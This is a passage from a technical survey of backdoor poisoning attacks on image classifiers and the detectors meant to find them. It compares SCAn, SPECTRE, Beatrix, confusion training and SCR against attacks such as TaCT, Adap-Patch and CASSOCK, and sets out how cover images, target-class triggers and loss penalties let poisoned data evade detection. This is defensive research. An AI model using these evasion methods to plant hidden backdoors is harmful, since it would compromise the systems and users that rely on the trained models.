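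The confusion-training study does not describe such a choice between two models, which may account for part of the conflict on CIFAR-10. Measuring how much would require separate results with and without augmentation, but the published figures give only the better of the two. Neither study explains how augmentation separates the groups. Random changes may make it harder for the network to memorise individual attack images, so it learns a stronger response to the trigger instead.

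Defenders often can't control how someone else trained a model, but if they have the training data, they can train a second network on it, with augmentation, and inspect that one. Qi and colleagues argue more generally that defenders should choose the training procedure and network for how clearly they expose the attack images, not for accuracy, because defenders don't have to deploy the network they use to inspect the data.

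### Different rules under the same name

In both of their studies, Qi and colleagues also used a lower threshold for SCAn than Tang and colleagues did, flagging a class when its score exceeded e ≈ 2.72 rather than e² ≈ 7.39. If both thresholds apply to J*, the lower one makes it easier to flag a class, so it can't explain why SCAn missed TaCT. It may explain why SCAn removed 2.4% of unpoisoned CIFAR-10 and 2.1% of unpoisoned GTSRB in the confusion-training study.

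For activation clustering, Qi and colleagues removed any cluster that contained less than 35% of its class, a rule that suits an attack with 150 images in a class of 5,000. Tang and colleagues had used the silhouette score instead, so their poor results and the 99.5% on GTSRB come from different tests.

Spectral signatures looks strong on GTSRB, with results of 97.5% and 98.7%, but the defender lost a quarter of the clean data. With 196 attack images, the defender had to remove up to 294 images from each of the 43 classes. In the confusion-training study, accuracy after retraining was 95.7%, compared with 96.9% without a defense, so the loss may be acceptable for traffic signs.

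Practical limits can force further changes. Qi and colleagues found that SCAn did not finish within two hours on a network whose representations have 1,280 numbers, so they first reduced the representations to 128 principal components. This reduction can discard the gap between attack and normal images. They did this for their own attacks and not for TaCT, but a results table that lists only the name SCAn would not show the change.

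Results also conflict for attacks other than TaCT. *RPP*, a 2026 paper on a certified detector, compares older detectors on ten attacks, including two by Qi and colleagues but not TaCT. For one of these two, Adap-Patch, *RPP* reports that activation clustering found 91.7% of the attack images, while Qi and colleagues measured 0% on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. Such a large difference suggests that the conflict over SCAn partly reflects how sensitive clustering methods are to the set-up.

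### Was the backdoor still source-specific?

The confusion-training study confirms that STRIP and SentiNet detect TaCT poorly on GTSRB. Qi and colleagues set STRIP to flag about 10% of clean images and SentiNet to flag 5%, and they gave SentiNet the trigger's location. STRIP detected 35.9% of the attack images and SentiNet detected 22.1%. SentiNet's results varied so much between runs that its average is consistent with one run at about 66% and two at 0%.

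On CIFAR-10, SentiNet detected all the attack images. Reconstructing a trigger with Neural Cleanse and training the network to ignore it cut the attack success rate from 99.6% to 4.0%. Tang and colleagues had found both detectors nearly useless against TaCT on this dataset. On GTSRB, the attack success rate was still 88.8% after the same Neural Cleanse procedure.

These two detectors rely on a trigger that works on pictures of many classes. Their success suggests that the trigger in the CIFAR-10 models also worked on pictures from outside the source class. Qi and colleagues used 150 cover images from two classes, a tenth of the 1,500 that Tang and colleagues had taken from three. The ratio of cover images to attack images was also lower, at 1 instead of 1.5. Not counting the target, six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in the re-test had neither attack nor cover images. In the original GTSRB experiments,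 196 cover images kept the off-source misclassification rate at 5.7%, but other groups have measured much higher rates.

The published success rates don't show whether the TaCT backdoor was source-specific. In the confusion-training study, Qi and colleagues define the attack success rate as an average over pictures from all classes except the target. If they applied this definition to TaCT, a rate of 99.6% would mean that the trigger worked on almost every picture, so the backdoor was not source-specific. They may instead have measured the rate only on the source class, as is usual for TaCT, but then the rate on other classes is unknown.

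If the trigger also worked on images from outside the source class, SCAn's 0% on CIFAR-10 would be harder to explain, because trigger dominance normally pushes attack and normal images apart. SPECTRE separated the two groups completely in the same experiment, which suggests that a gap existed and SCAn failed to find it. Measuring the off-source rate and the Mahalanobis distance between the groups on the same models would show whether TaCT had hidden the attack images from SCAn or whether there were too few of them to raise J above that of a clean class.

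## Later attacks that break the assumptions of the decomposition

In the original tests of SCAn, an attacker who knew about the defense could change only the trigger. Attackers in later studies also change which images carry the trigger, build the trigger from features of the target class, or train the network themselves. SCAn assumes that the attack images in an infected class form one compact group, that this group has its own identity, and that its variation follows the same Gaussian distribution as that of the normal images. Each of these attacks breaks at least one of these assumptions.

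### Attack images that do not form a compact group

In their study of latent separability, Qi and colleagues designed two attacks that bring the representations of attack and normal images closer together by poisoning alone. Both attacks use cover images, as TaCT does, but draw them at random from all classes, so one stop sign with the trigger may be labeled "speed limit" while another keeps its correct label. Under TaCT, the network can learn a class rule such as "a stop sign with the trigger is a speed limit". No such rule fits the data with the two newer attacks, so the network has to combine the trigger with incidental details of each picture.

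The cover images also weaken the backdoor, so the attacker uses a stronger trigger after deployment than in the training data. The trigger also varies between poisoned images, which should scatter their representations. Both versions of the attack are source-agnostic. Adap-Blend uses a faint overlay, and Adap-Patch uses small patches.

In principle, scattering can lower J considerably. Suppose the attack images carry four triggers in equal numbers, and each trigger moves the representation 5 units in a direction at right angles to the other three. The mean of the attack images is then only 2.5 units from the mean of the normal ones. J depends on the square of this distance, so for a class with 5,000 normal and 150 attack images, the correct split has a J of about 910 instead of 3,641.

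The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 150 attack images, averaged over three runs. The first number in each pair is the percentage of attack images a detector removed, and the second is the percentage of clean images it removed. The scattered-pixel attack is an older one, to which Qi and colleagues added cover images.

| Trigger | Cover images | Attack success rate | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
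| Ordinary overlay | none | 89.0% | 0 / 0 | 96.4 / 0.2 |
| Varied overlay (Adap-Blend) | 150 | 76.5% | 0 / 1.2 | 6.9 / 0.5 |
| Several patches | none | 100% | 92.0 / 11.5 | 94.7 / 0.2 |
| Several patches (Adap-Patch) | 300 | 98.8% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 |
| Scattered pixels | none | 87.7% | 55.3 / 7.5 | 64.0 / 0.3 |
| Scattered pixels | 150 | 73.8% | 0 / 0 | 10.0 / 0.4 |

SCAn removed none of the attack images in either new attack. For the overlay, this is weak evidence that the new design works, because SCAn also missed every attack image with an ordinary overlay. SPECTRE's drop from 96.4% to 6.9% is better evidence.

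The patch and pixel attacks are a better test of SCAn because each pair differs only in whether cover images are used. Adding cover images lowered SCAn's removal rate from 92.0% to 0% for patches and from 55.3% to 0% for pixels. Scattering alone had much less effect than expected from the four-trigger example, since SCAn still found most of the attack images with several patches and no cover images. The network may have learned similar responses to all the patches.

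Choosing cover images from all classes also seems to help the attack evade detection. When Qi and colleagues added the same varied patches to TaCT but kept its few cover classes, SPECTRE still detected at least 90% of the attack images.

The silhouette scores for the true division agree with these results, at 0.107 for Adap-Blend and 0.086 for Adap-Patch, compared with 0.287 for TaCT. The groups had not merged completely. When Qi and colleagues used the true labels to search for the best flat boundary, the two distributions still differed, though much less than under the older attacks. The researchers leave open whether poisoning alone can make the groups indistinguishable.

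### The price of staying hidden

More cover images hide the attack images better but make the trigger less reliable. In an experiment with 150 attack images and the varied overlay, SPECTRE removed 67.3% of the attack images with no cover images, 6.9% with 150 cover images, and none with 200 or more. The attack success rate fell from 89.0% with no cover images to 56.5% with 450.

Qi and colleagues also increased the number of attack images from 50 to 1,000, with cover images in proportion, and found that both attacks became much easier to detect as the number approached 1,000. They explain that a pattern repeated so often becomes statistically prominent, and the network learns a strong response to it despite the cover images. The larger number and the stronger response both raise J, which should help SCAn. The original CIFAR-10 tests of SCAn used 1,000 attack images, so they would not have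 shown how well it detects attacks of this kind when they are stealthiest.

With 50 attack images, Adap-Blend had a success rate of only 18.1%, while Adap-Patch still reached 75.1%. Using so few images was not enough to hide an ordinary overlay from SPECTRE, which caught 84% of the attack images.

Results varied more on other datasets and networks. On GTSRB, SCAn removed none of the Adap-Blend attack images but 35.6% of the Adap-Patch ones, along with 4.6% of the clean images. Qi and colleagues had raised the share of attack images for Adap-Patch to 0.5% of the training set (about 196 images) because the attack was less effective with more classes, but its success rate was still only 63.1%. SCAn removed no attack images in two other networks trained on CIFAR-10. It also removed none from a ten-class subset of ImageNet, but it missed the ordinary attacks there too, so that result does not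 show that the new design helped.

An attacker who evades SCAn this way may lose some of TaCT's advantages. The Adap-Patch trigger works on pictures of any class, and STRIP and Neural Cleanse are designed to detect triggers of that kind. In CIFAR-10 networks, STRIP caught 99.9% of incoming pictures with the strongest version of the trigger, and the repair procedure from Neural Cleanse cut the attack success rate to 2.2%. The attacker could avoid STRIP by using a weaker trigger after deployment, but the attack would then succeed less often. In one test, STRIP caught 5.3% of the pictures and the attack succeeded 25.6% of the time. Adap-Blend resisted both defenses. STRIP caught 7.4% of its pictures while flagging 10% of clean ones, and Neural Cleanse left its success rate at 72.4%.

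In their later study of confusion training, Qi and colleagues argue that these failures all occur because the defender trains a network in the usual way and hopes that attack and normal images will separate by themselves, although an attacker can suppress that separation.

### Triggers made from the target class

SCAn also needs the attack images to have a different identity from the normal images in the target class. A stop sign with a yellow sticker contains nothing typical of speed-limit signs, so the network has to represent "stop sign with sticker" as an additional way of belonging to the speed-limit class. If the trigger consists of features typical of speed-limit signs, the attack images may lie much closer to the normal ones.

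Wang and colleagues used this idea and a simpler one in *CASSOCK*, a set of three source-specific attacks. CASSOCK-Trans uses an ordinary trigger but makes it fainter on attack images than on cover images. CASSOCK-Cont takes the trigger from images that a network confidently classifies as the target class. CASSOCK-Comp combines the two methods.

They compared these attacks with an ordinary source-specific attack on 100 poisoned datasets for SCAn and 100 infected models for Neural Cleanse. Since they assumed the defender knows that the backdoor is source-specific, they ran Neural Cleanse separately on each pair of classes. The table shows the share of poisoned datasets or infected models that each detector caught.

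| Attack | SCAn, CIFAR-10 | SCAn, GTSRB | Pairwise Neural Cleanse, CIFAR-10 | Pairwise Neural Cleanse, GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary source-specific | 64% | 61% | 41% | 46% |
| CASSOCK-Trans | 35% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| CASSOCK-Cont | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| CASSOCK-Comp | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The attacks were also no less effective. CASSOCK-Comp succeeded on 96.3% of triggered source-class images on CIFAR-10 and 96.2% on GTSRB, with off-source misclassification rates of 1.7% and 1.9%. It did better on both measures than the ordinary attack described earlier.

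Wang and colleagues explain Neural Cleanse's failure much as they explain SCAn's. A trigger made of the target class's own features creates no shortcut between the classes for the search to find. The results also weaken the case for searching every pair of classes, since that method missed more than half of the models even with the ordinary attack.

However, the near-zero detection rates come from poisoning combined with a change to the training loss. CASSOCK-Cont and CASSOCK-Comp add a term that keeps the source and target classes clearly apart in the network's predictions. Without this term, CASSOCK-Cont had lower accuracy, a lower success rate and a higher off-source rate. A TaCT attacker can't add it because they don't control training. Wang and colleagues describe a scenario in which the attacker only supplies data and the user runs SCAn on it, but an attacker in that position couldn't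 change the loss.

SCAn apparently inspected networks trained with the altered loss. A defender who has the poisoned data could instead train a network with the ordinary loss and inspect that, but the published rates don't show what SCAn would find there. CASSOCK-Trans, which needs only poisoned data, roughly halved SCAn's detection rate. The rate fell by about 30 percentage points, much more than chance would produce with 100 datasets.

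The starting rates of 64% and 61% are also low compared with the original tests, in which SCAn caught 99.5% of infected classes with almost no false alarms. The number of attack images may explain much of the difference. *CASSOCK* describes the poisoning rate as a share of the source class, so 5% would be 250 attack images on CIFAR-10 and about 46 for an average GTSRB class, compared with the 1,000 and 800 that Tang and colleagues used.

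For the average GTSRB class, 46 attack images at a distance of 5 give the correct split a J of about 1,100. A clean class of 912 images has a J of 581 in one dimension and a higher J in many dimensions. SCAn would therefore have had difficulty detecting the ordinary attack too, and even a moderate reduction in distance could make the attacked class look clean.

### Poisoned pictures that already belong to the target class

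An attacker can avoid adding a foreign identity to the target class by poisoning only pictures that already belong to it and leaving their labels correct, so checking the labels would reveal no mistakes. In *Checkerboard*, the poisoned pictures contain a faint pattern that the network learns to treat as additional evidence of the target class. After deployment, the network assigns pictures from other classes to the target class when they contain the same pattern, so the backdoor is source-agnostic.

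The attack succeeded 95.7% of the time on CIFAR-10 with 20 poisoned pictures, and 83.8% of the time on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with 520. SCAn gave the target class a J* of 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 on the ImageNet subset, far below the threshold of 7.39. The poisoned and normal pictures from CIFAR-10 overlapped heavily in a plot of the first two principal components, with a slight shift between them.

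The two scores are not equally informative about the assumption of a separate identity. SCAn would probably have missed 20 poisoned pictures in a class of 5,000 even if they had formed a clear group. At a distance of 5, the correct split has a J of about 500, and the distance would have to be nearly 13 for J to reach the 3,183 of a clean class in one dimension. The clean set, 1% of CIFAR-10, was also small. Its 500 pictures are not enough for an invertible covariance matrix with 512 dimensions.

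The ImageNet result is more informative. The 520 poisoned pictures made up 40% of the target class, and J should be very sensitive at that share. They replaced existing pictures, so the class did not grow. If the groups were a distance of 3 apart, the correct split would have a J of about 2,800, more than three times the value of 828 for a clean class of that size in one dimension. The score of 0.31 therefore suggests a small gap between the groups, although SCAn's estimate of the normal variation, based on about 1,300 clean pictures, was still rough.

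Correct labels do not guarantee a small gap. When Qi and colleagues tested another clean-label attack, CL, with 300 attack images, SCAn found all of them. CL makes its pictures hard to recognise by distorting them, so the network has to rely on the trigger. The pictures in *Checkerboard* keep their ordinary features, which support the label without the pattern. This probably explains why its poisoned pictures stay close to the normal ones.

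### Groups that differ in more than their mean

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* criticises SCAn on three grounds: it distinguishes the two groups only by their means, it assumes that both are Gaussian with the same covariance, and its online version needs about 50 attack images before it becomes reliable. Tang and colleagues had estimated this last limit themselves.

Because SCAn relies on means, it can fail to separate attack images from normal images with the same mean. Suppose, in one dimension, that a class contains 5,000 normal images with a variance of 1 and 1,000 attack images with the same mean but a variance of 9. The correct division into attack and normal images has a J of 0, because the distance between the means is 0. SCAn's loop would instead split the class through the middle, with a J of about 6,800. A clean class of the same size has a J of about 3,800, so the infected class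 might still stand out. But each half would contain about 500 attack images, so the split would be useless for removing them.

The researchers checked the Gaussian assumption by running a Shapiro–Wilk test, which measures how well a sample fits a normal distribution, on each feature of the representation. About 60% of the features failed at the 95% confidence level, compared with the roughly 5% that would be expected to fail if all the features were normal.

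The result is less damaging to SCAn than it sounds. With a large sample, normality tests can detect small departures, and they do not measure how much each departure changes J. Departures that all classes share also largely cancel in J*. In the same study, SCAn worked well against fixed triggers on GTSRB and CIFAR-10, so non-normal features alone are not enough to defeat it.

The researchers tested the Gaussian model more directly with their own detector, which examines products of features. When they replaced its comparison of two groups with a Mahalanobis distance like SCAn's, its F1 score against image-specific triggers fell from 91.1% to 75.0% on GTSRB and from 90.9% to 15.4% on CIFAR-10. The Gaussian model evidently can affect detection, though the CIFAR-10 scores come from only ten infected models. Tang and colleagues had listed a more precise approximation for specific tasks as future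 work.

### Triggers that differ from image to image

The main experiment in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* uses dynamic triggers, which a second network generates separately for each picture. A trigger made for one picture should have no effect on another. The infected GTSRB models correctly labeled 96.1% of pictures that carried another picture's trigger.

The table shows how well SCAn identified infected classes. The last row is for ISSBA, an attack that hides a message in each picture as invisible noise.

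| Trigger | Dataset | Infected models | Target classes found | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | GTSRB | 172 | 95.9% | 96.5% | 96.2% |
| Dynamic | GTSRB | 43 | 44.2% | 31.7% | 36.9% |
| Fixed | CIFAR-10 | 40 | 92.5% | 90.2% | 91.4% |
| Dynamic | CIFAR-10 | 10 | 40.0% | 57.1% | 47.1% |
| ISSBA | ImageNet subset | 20 | 40.0% | 72.7% | 51.6% |

On GTSRB, SCAn found 19 of the 43 target classes and raised about 41 false alarms. On CIFAR-10, it found four of ten, so one more success would have raised the detection rate by ten percentage points. The researchers rewrote SCAn from the original MATLAB code, but a programming error is unlikely to explain the drop because their version got good results for fixed triggers.

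Other results for SCAn on triggers of this kind are much better. In the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, Qi and colleagues found that it removed between 62.9% and 97.0% of the attack images with dynamic or ISSBA triggers. On GTSRB, it removed 84.8% of the attack images with dynamic triggers, along with 3.2% of the clean ones. These figures are for images and the F1 scores are for classes, but SCAn has to find the target class in most runs to remove most of the attack images.

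In *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, the attacker trained the trigger generator together with the classifier, so each could adapt to the other. But in the study by Qi and colleagues, the attacker could only supply poisoned images, and the victim trained a new network on them.

The training data also differed. In the joint training, about 10% of the pictures carried a trigger made for another picture and kept their correct labels. These pictures act as cover images, because the network can't fit them by responding to every trigger. Qi and colleagues list no cover images for their version of the attack. Their own experiments with patches and pixels showed that such images can strongly affect SCAn, so this difference may explain much of the conflict. If so, dynamic triggers are less of a problem for SCAn than the correctly labelled pictures used with them.

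This explanation doesn't cover ISSBA, whose trigger generator is trained in advance. The two studies tested ISSBA on different datasets and networks, and neither separates the effect of the trigger from the effects of the dataset and network.

If an attacker trains the network and delivers only the finished model, the defender can use only the online version of SCAn. On GTSRB, its F1 score for individual images fell from 91.4% with fixed triggers to 75.3% with dynamic ones. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 93.5% to 33.0%.

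## Later detectors that model variation differently

SCAn measures normal variation once, on clean images from all classes, and assumes that it is Gaussian and the same in every class. Later detectors estimate this variation from the suspect class, describe it with more than a mean and a covariance, or rebuild it for each image. Confusion training instead retrains the network so that attack images stand out more.

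| Detector | What it compares an image with | How it finds the infected class | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAn | two group means, scaled by variation shared across classes | likelihood ratio, compared across classes | 1,000 in the main comparison |
| SPECTRE | the estimated normal part of its own class | ranking of classes by outlier score | none |
| Beatrix | normal ranges for products of activations | kernel test, compared across classes | 30 per class |
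| Confusion training | the label predicted by a deliberately confused network | likelihood ratio with a fixed threshold | 2,000, without labels |
| SCR | a blend of clean images from its own class | size of a shared shift, compared across classes | 30 per class |

### SPECTRE: estimating variation from the suspect class

Because the ordinary covariance of an infected class already includes the gap between attack and normal images, SPECTRE, the detector by Hayase and colleagues, estimates what the covariance would be without the attack images. It needs no clean set, and it lets each class have its own variation, so restaurants may vary more than beagles. For the suspect class, it

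1. centres the representations and keeps their first k principal components,
2. computes a robust mean μ̂ and covariance Σ̂, which a minority of unusual images can't distort much,
3. whitens each representation, z = Σ̂^(−1/2)(r − μ̂), so that normal images should have a variance of 1 in every direction,
4. and removes the images with the highest outlier scores, 1.5 times as many as the expected number of attack images.

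SPECTRE first projects the data onto k dimensions because a guaranteed robust estimate in d dimensions needs at least on the order of d² images. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Hayase and colleagues, d was 4,096, so d² was about 17 million, but each class had only 5,000 images. If k is too small, the projection can discard the gap between poisoned and clean images. If k is too large, the projection keeps some directions in which normal images are far from Gaussian. SPECTRE therefore includes a procedure for choosing k.

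The outlier score, called the quantum entropy (QUE) score, is

τ = zᵀQz / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ_z − I) / (‖Σ_z‖ − 1))

Here Σ_z is the covariance of all the whitened representations in the class, ‖Σ_z‖ is the largest variance in any direction, and Tr(Q) is the sum of Q's diagonal entries. With α = 0, every direction counts equally and τ is proportional to the squared distance from the centre. With a very large α, only the direction of greatest spread counts, and τ becomes the spectral signatures score computed on whitened data. Values in between allow for attack images that differ in several directions.

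The lighting example shows what the robust estimate adds. The class has 800 normal and 200 attack images. Its horizontal variance is 25 and its vertical variance is 5, of which 4 comes from the gap between normal and attack images. Even an estimator simpler than SPECTRE's, based on the median absolute deviation (MAD), puts the vertical variance at 1.9. After whitening with this estimate, the horizontal variance is 1 and the vertical variance is 2.6, so the gap lies in the direction of greatest spread. With α = 4, attack images score about 20 times as high as normal ones on average.

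This works only if attack images are a clear minority. If they make up 46% of the class, as in some of the original GTSRB experiments, the same estimator gives a vertical variance of 12.4, which is worse than the ordinary variance of 7.2. Whitening would then shrink the gap instead of magnifying it. SCAn avoids this problem because it measures variation on other images.

*Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* proves that the robust covariance estimate is essential to SPECTRE. Under conditions where SPECTRE has a guarantee, whitening with the ordinary covariance makes the spread equal in every direction, so the direction of greatest spread is effectively random. Removing the examples with the highest scores then may not lower the share of poisoned data.

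SPECTRE must also pick the right class, which it failed to do on GTSRB. In their confusion-training study, Qi and colleagues let it remove images from the highest-scoring half of the classes, but it still caught no TaCT images, so the target class probably ranked in the lower half. One possible reason is that GTSRB's repeated frames of each physical sign form small groups within clean classes, and a method that examines each class alone may mistake these groups for attack images.

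### Beatrix: products of activations

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* criticises SCAn for relying on differences in means, and its own detector, Beatrix, uses products of activations instead. A convolutional layer has n channels, each of which outputs a small map of activations. If v is a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position in the map, the Gram matrix is

G = vvᵀ

An entry of G is large when its two channels respond strongly at the same positions. Beatrix also computes Gram matrices of higher order, Gᵖ = (vᵖ(vᵖ)ᵀ)^(1/p), with the powers taken entry by entry. The higher orders give more weight to the strongest activations.

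For a random vector x with mean u and covariance S, the expected value of xxᵀ is uuᵀ + S. Two groups with equal means but different covariances therefore have different average products. In the earlier example, where attack and normal images had the same mean but variances of 9 and 1, the correct split had a J of 0, but if the shared mean is 0, the average squares are 9 and 1.

Beatrix checks an image in three steps:

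1. For each entry of the Gram matrices, it records the median and the MAD over the clean images of the class.
2. It compares the new image's entries with the range from 10 MADs below the median to 10 above. An entry within the range contributes 0, and an entry outside contributes the relative amount by which it exceeds the limit.
3. It averages the contributions and flags the image if the result is above a threshold that, for example, 95% of clean images stay below.

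Using 512 channels and orders 1 to 4 gives 525,312 entries. Thirty clean images are too few to estimate a covariance matrix for that many entries, so Beatrix treats each entry separately.

To find the infected class, Beatrix collects the flagged and unflagged images that the model assigned to each class and compares the two groups' representations. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which relies on a measure of similarity called a kernel. A common choice is

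k(x, y) = exp(−β‖x − y‖²)

This similarity is 1 for identical representations and close to 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average within the second, minus twice the average between them. Unlike J, the squared MMD can detect any difference between two distributions given enough data. Beatrix subtracts a multiple of each within-group average from it, which makes the test more reliable for small or unequal groups. It then applies SCAn's outlier test and threshold across classes.

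Beatrix found 95.3% of the infected GTSRB classes with a precision of 87.2%, and all ten infected CIFAR-10 classes with a precision of 83.3%, when triggers were generated separately for each image. For fixed triggers, its advantage over SCAn shrank to 0.6 and 1.3 percentage points in F1 score. But Beatrix can check an incoming image for a trigger without first accumulating attack images, and it took about 35 microseconds per image on GTSRB, compared with more than 13 seconds for SCAn.

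Replacing Beatrix's medians and MADs with means and variances lowered its F1 score for infected CIFAR-10 classes from 90.9% to 62.5%. With medians, Beatrix could still identify the infected class from eight clean images per class, or from 30 images per class when five of them were contaminated.

An attacker who controls training can make Beatrix much less effective by adding a penalty for differences between the Gram matrices of attack and normal images. In one CIFAR-10 test with this penalty, the model still had 89.8% accuracy and a 94.6% attack success rate, but Beatrix caught only 51.7% of attack images at a false positive rate of 1%. A stronger penalty cut detection to 14.0%, though accuracy also fell to 69.5%. The first result is more worrying, because an attacker might well accept a loss of about four points of accuracy, but the researchers emphasise the damage that the stronger penalty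 does to the model.

### Confusion training: making clean images hard to fit

The detectors described so far inspect whatever representations ordinary training happens to produce. In confusion training, Qi and colleagues continue to train the network on the suspect data while also teaching it wrong labels for a set of clean images. The loss is

[ℓ(suspect images, given labels) + (λ − 1)·ℓ(clean images, wrong labels)] / λ

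With λ = 20, the wrong labels receive 95% of the weight. The program draws new wrong labels at every step so that the network can't memorise them. It never draws the label presumed correct. The network gradually loses the connection between a stop sign's appearance and the label "stop", but it keeps the connection between the trigger and the target class because the clean images contain no triggers. At the end, an image is suspect if the network still predicts its given label.

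A single round leaves too many clean images among the suspects, so the program runs six rounds. After each of the first five, it keeps the images with the lowest loss for the next round. For CIFAR-10, the set shrinks from 50,000 images to 25,000, 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 and then 500. If all 150 attack images remain, their share rises from 0.3% to 30%, which makes the backdoor easier to learn and the clean task harder.

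The last step limits removal to classes that look infected, using a Gaussian mixture test modelled on SCAn's. For each class, the program reduces the representations to two principal components and divides them into images that the network still fits and images that it doesn't. It then computes

L = (likelihood under two Gaussians / likelihood under one Gaussian)^(1/n)

and counts the class as infected if L is above 2.

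Unlike SCAn's test, this one uses the network's predictions to determine the two groups, so it needs no untangling loop. It also gives each group its own covariance, and the n-th root removes the effect of class size that complicates J. The program judges each class separately, so the test can work with two classes, where J* is useless.

The fixed threshold is demanding, however. If the two groups have equal covariances and lie a distance d apart in units of their own spread, then

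ln L = ½ ln(1 + p(1 − p)d²)

so L exceeds 2 only if p(1 − p)d² is above 3. For 150 attack images in a class with 5,000 normal ones, d must be more than 10.3. Confusion training has to create a large separation before its class test can work.

It evidently did so in tests by Qi and colleagues. Against TaCT, the method found 100% of the attack images on CIFAR-10 and 98.5% on GTSRB, with false positive rates of 1.5% and 2.4%. Models retrained on the remaining data had attack success rates of 1.2% and 1.9%. With 250 clean images instead of 2,000, the method still found every TaCT image on CIFAR-10, but the false positive rate rose to 16.8%. The procedure took 150 minutes on one graphics processor, about twice as long as spectral signatures.

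In principle, TaCT should be hard for this method to detect. The method assumes that the network can still fit the attack images after losing the ability to recognise ordinary ones, but a TaCT backdoor depends on recognising the source class. Qi and colleagues suggest that the network can fit triggered images anyway because they are so unlike clean data. Alternatively, their CIFAR-10 backdoor may not have been very source-specific, since it used only 150 cover images.

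Later results partly fit the second explanation. When Yang and colleagues tested confusion training on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 attack images and 1,500 cover images, it found 82.7% of the attack images. The smaller clean set of 300 images is unlikely to explain the misses, given the earlier result with 250. The 173 attack images it missed would probably be enough to plant the backdoor again.

Confusion training also depends on the choice of network. It was stable with ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 but often failed with VGG16 and DenseNet121, which Qi and colleagues attribute to these networks being harder to train. This is a minor limitation for a defender who has the training data, since they can clean it with one network and then train another on the cleaned data.

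### SCR: rebuilding each image from clean ones

Of the later detectors, Semantic Counterfactual Residualization (SCR), by Yang and colleagues, is the closest to SCAn. It also subtracts what is normal for a class and looks for two groups in the remainder. But SCAn subtracts the same identity from every image in a group, while SCR computes a separate baseline for each image.

**Reconstruction.** For an image with features h and label c, SCR takes the features h₁, …, h_M of M clean images from class c and chooses weights α₁, …, α_M that minimise

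‖h − Σ α_j h_j‖² + λ‖α‖²

with every α_j at least 0 and all of them adding up to 1. The result, Σ α_j h_j, is a convex combination, which means a weighted average that always lies somewhere between the clean images. With λ = 0, it is the closest such point to h. A larger λ makes the weights more equal, and in the limit the reconstruction is the class mean.

**Residual.** SCR then subtracts the reconstruction:

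r = h − Σ α_j h_j

Suppose the horizontal coordinate again measures lighting and the vertical one the effect of the trigger. Three clean images lie at (−5, 0), (0, 0) and (5, 0), and an attack image lies at (4, 5). Subtracting the class mean leaves (4, 5), which still includes the lighting. The best convex combination with λ = 0 is (4, 0), so SCR's residual is (0, 5), which contains only the effect of the trigger.

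SCR removes the lighting using images from the same class, so unlike SCAn it doesn't assume universal variation or need an invertible covariance matrix. But a clean image at (8, 0), brighter than any of the references, would have a residual of (3, 0), so a large residual alone is weak evidence of poisoning.

**Mixture.** SCR looks for a shift that many residuals in a class share. It models them as

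p(r) = (1 − π)·N(r; 0, I) + π·N(r; u, I)

The first part represents normal images and stays fixed at zero. The second represents a group of images, with share π, that all differ from their reconstructions by about u. An expectation-maximisation algorithm estimates π and u. In its standard form, it computes the probability that each image belongs to the shifted group,

γ_i = π / (π + (1 − π)·exp(½‖u‖² − uᵀr_i))

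then sets u to the average of the residuals weighted by these probabilities and π to the average probability, and repeats. Yang and colleagues also keep π between a lower and an upper limit. Unlike SCAn's loop, which gives each image a definite label and moves both means, this is a true mixture with only one mean to find.

**Class screening.** The strength of the shift in class c is U_c = ‖u_c‖/√d, where d is the number of features. SCR compares it with the other classes:

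Z_c = (U_c − median of U) / MAD of U

and examines the class further if Z_c is above 10. Without the factor of 1.4826 that SCAn uses, this corresponds to a threshold of about 6.7 on the scale of J*, close to SCAn's 7.39. The test has no absolute value, so a class with an unusually weak shift can't trigger a false alarm. And since u is an average, U_c does not automatically grow with the number of images.

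**Scoring.** Within a suspect class, each image receives the score s = uᵀr/‖u‖, the length of its residual along the shared shift. SCR computes the same score for the clean images, each reconstructed without using itself, and flags an image if its score exceeds

τ = mean + t·(standard deviation)·√(1 + 1/M)

where t is the 99th percentile of Student's t-distribution with M − 1 degrees of freedom. With 30 clean images, the threshold lies 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With three, it lies eight above, which helps explain why detection suffers when there are very few references. The detection rate levelled off at about 30 references per class.

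### What the individual reconstruction contributes

Yang and colleagues replaced the reconstruction with simpler alternatives and left the other steps unchanged. The table shows the share of attack images found, averaged over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on each of the other datasets.

| What SCR subtracts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best convex combination | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
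| Mean of all clean images in the class | 90.5% | 77.5% | 44.4% |
| Mean of the five closest clean images | 80.1% | 88.4% | 65.6% |
| Closest clean image | 18.1% | 0% | 0% |

The variant that subtracts the class mean is the closest to SCAn. Its 44.4% on Tiny ImageNet is what four complete successes and five complete failures would give. This suggests that the individual reconstruction mainly helps SCR find the infected class. On CIFAR-10, even this variant did far better than SCAn, which averaged 40%, so much of the improvement there must come from the other changes. On Tiny ImageNet, it did worse than SCAn's 66%.

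The closest clean image is a poor baseline, probably because it has its own peculiarities. The difference between two independent images has twice the variance of one image around the class mean, and averaging several reference images removes most of the extra variance.

The direction of the residual also matters. When Yang and colleagues scored images by the residual's length instead of its component along the shared shift, detection fell to 70.2% on CIFAR-10 and 16.0% on CIFAR-100.

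Without class screening, SCR flagged between 47% and 63% of all clean images. The mixture evidently fits a shared shift in clean classes too, and the images used to estimate that shift score higher along it than the separate references do. SCAn similarly gives clean classes a large J because it fits and tests its model on the same images. Both methods deal with this by comparing classes.

### SCR and the other detectors on TaCT

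Yang and colleagues also tested two detectors from 2025 that use other signals. FLARE, which needs no clean data, combines activations from several layers and looks for a subspace that separates poisoned images from clean ones. Activation-gradient detection (AGPD) examines the directions of gradients, which describe how the network's output responds to small changes in its activations.

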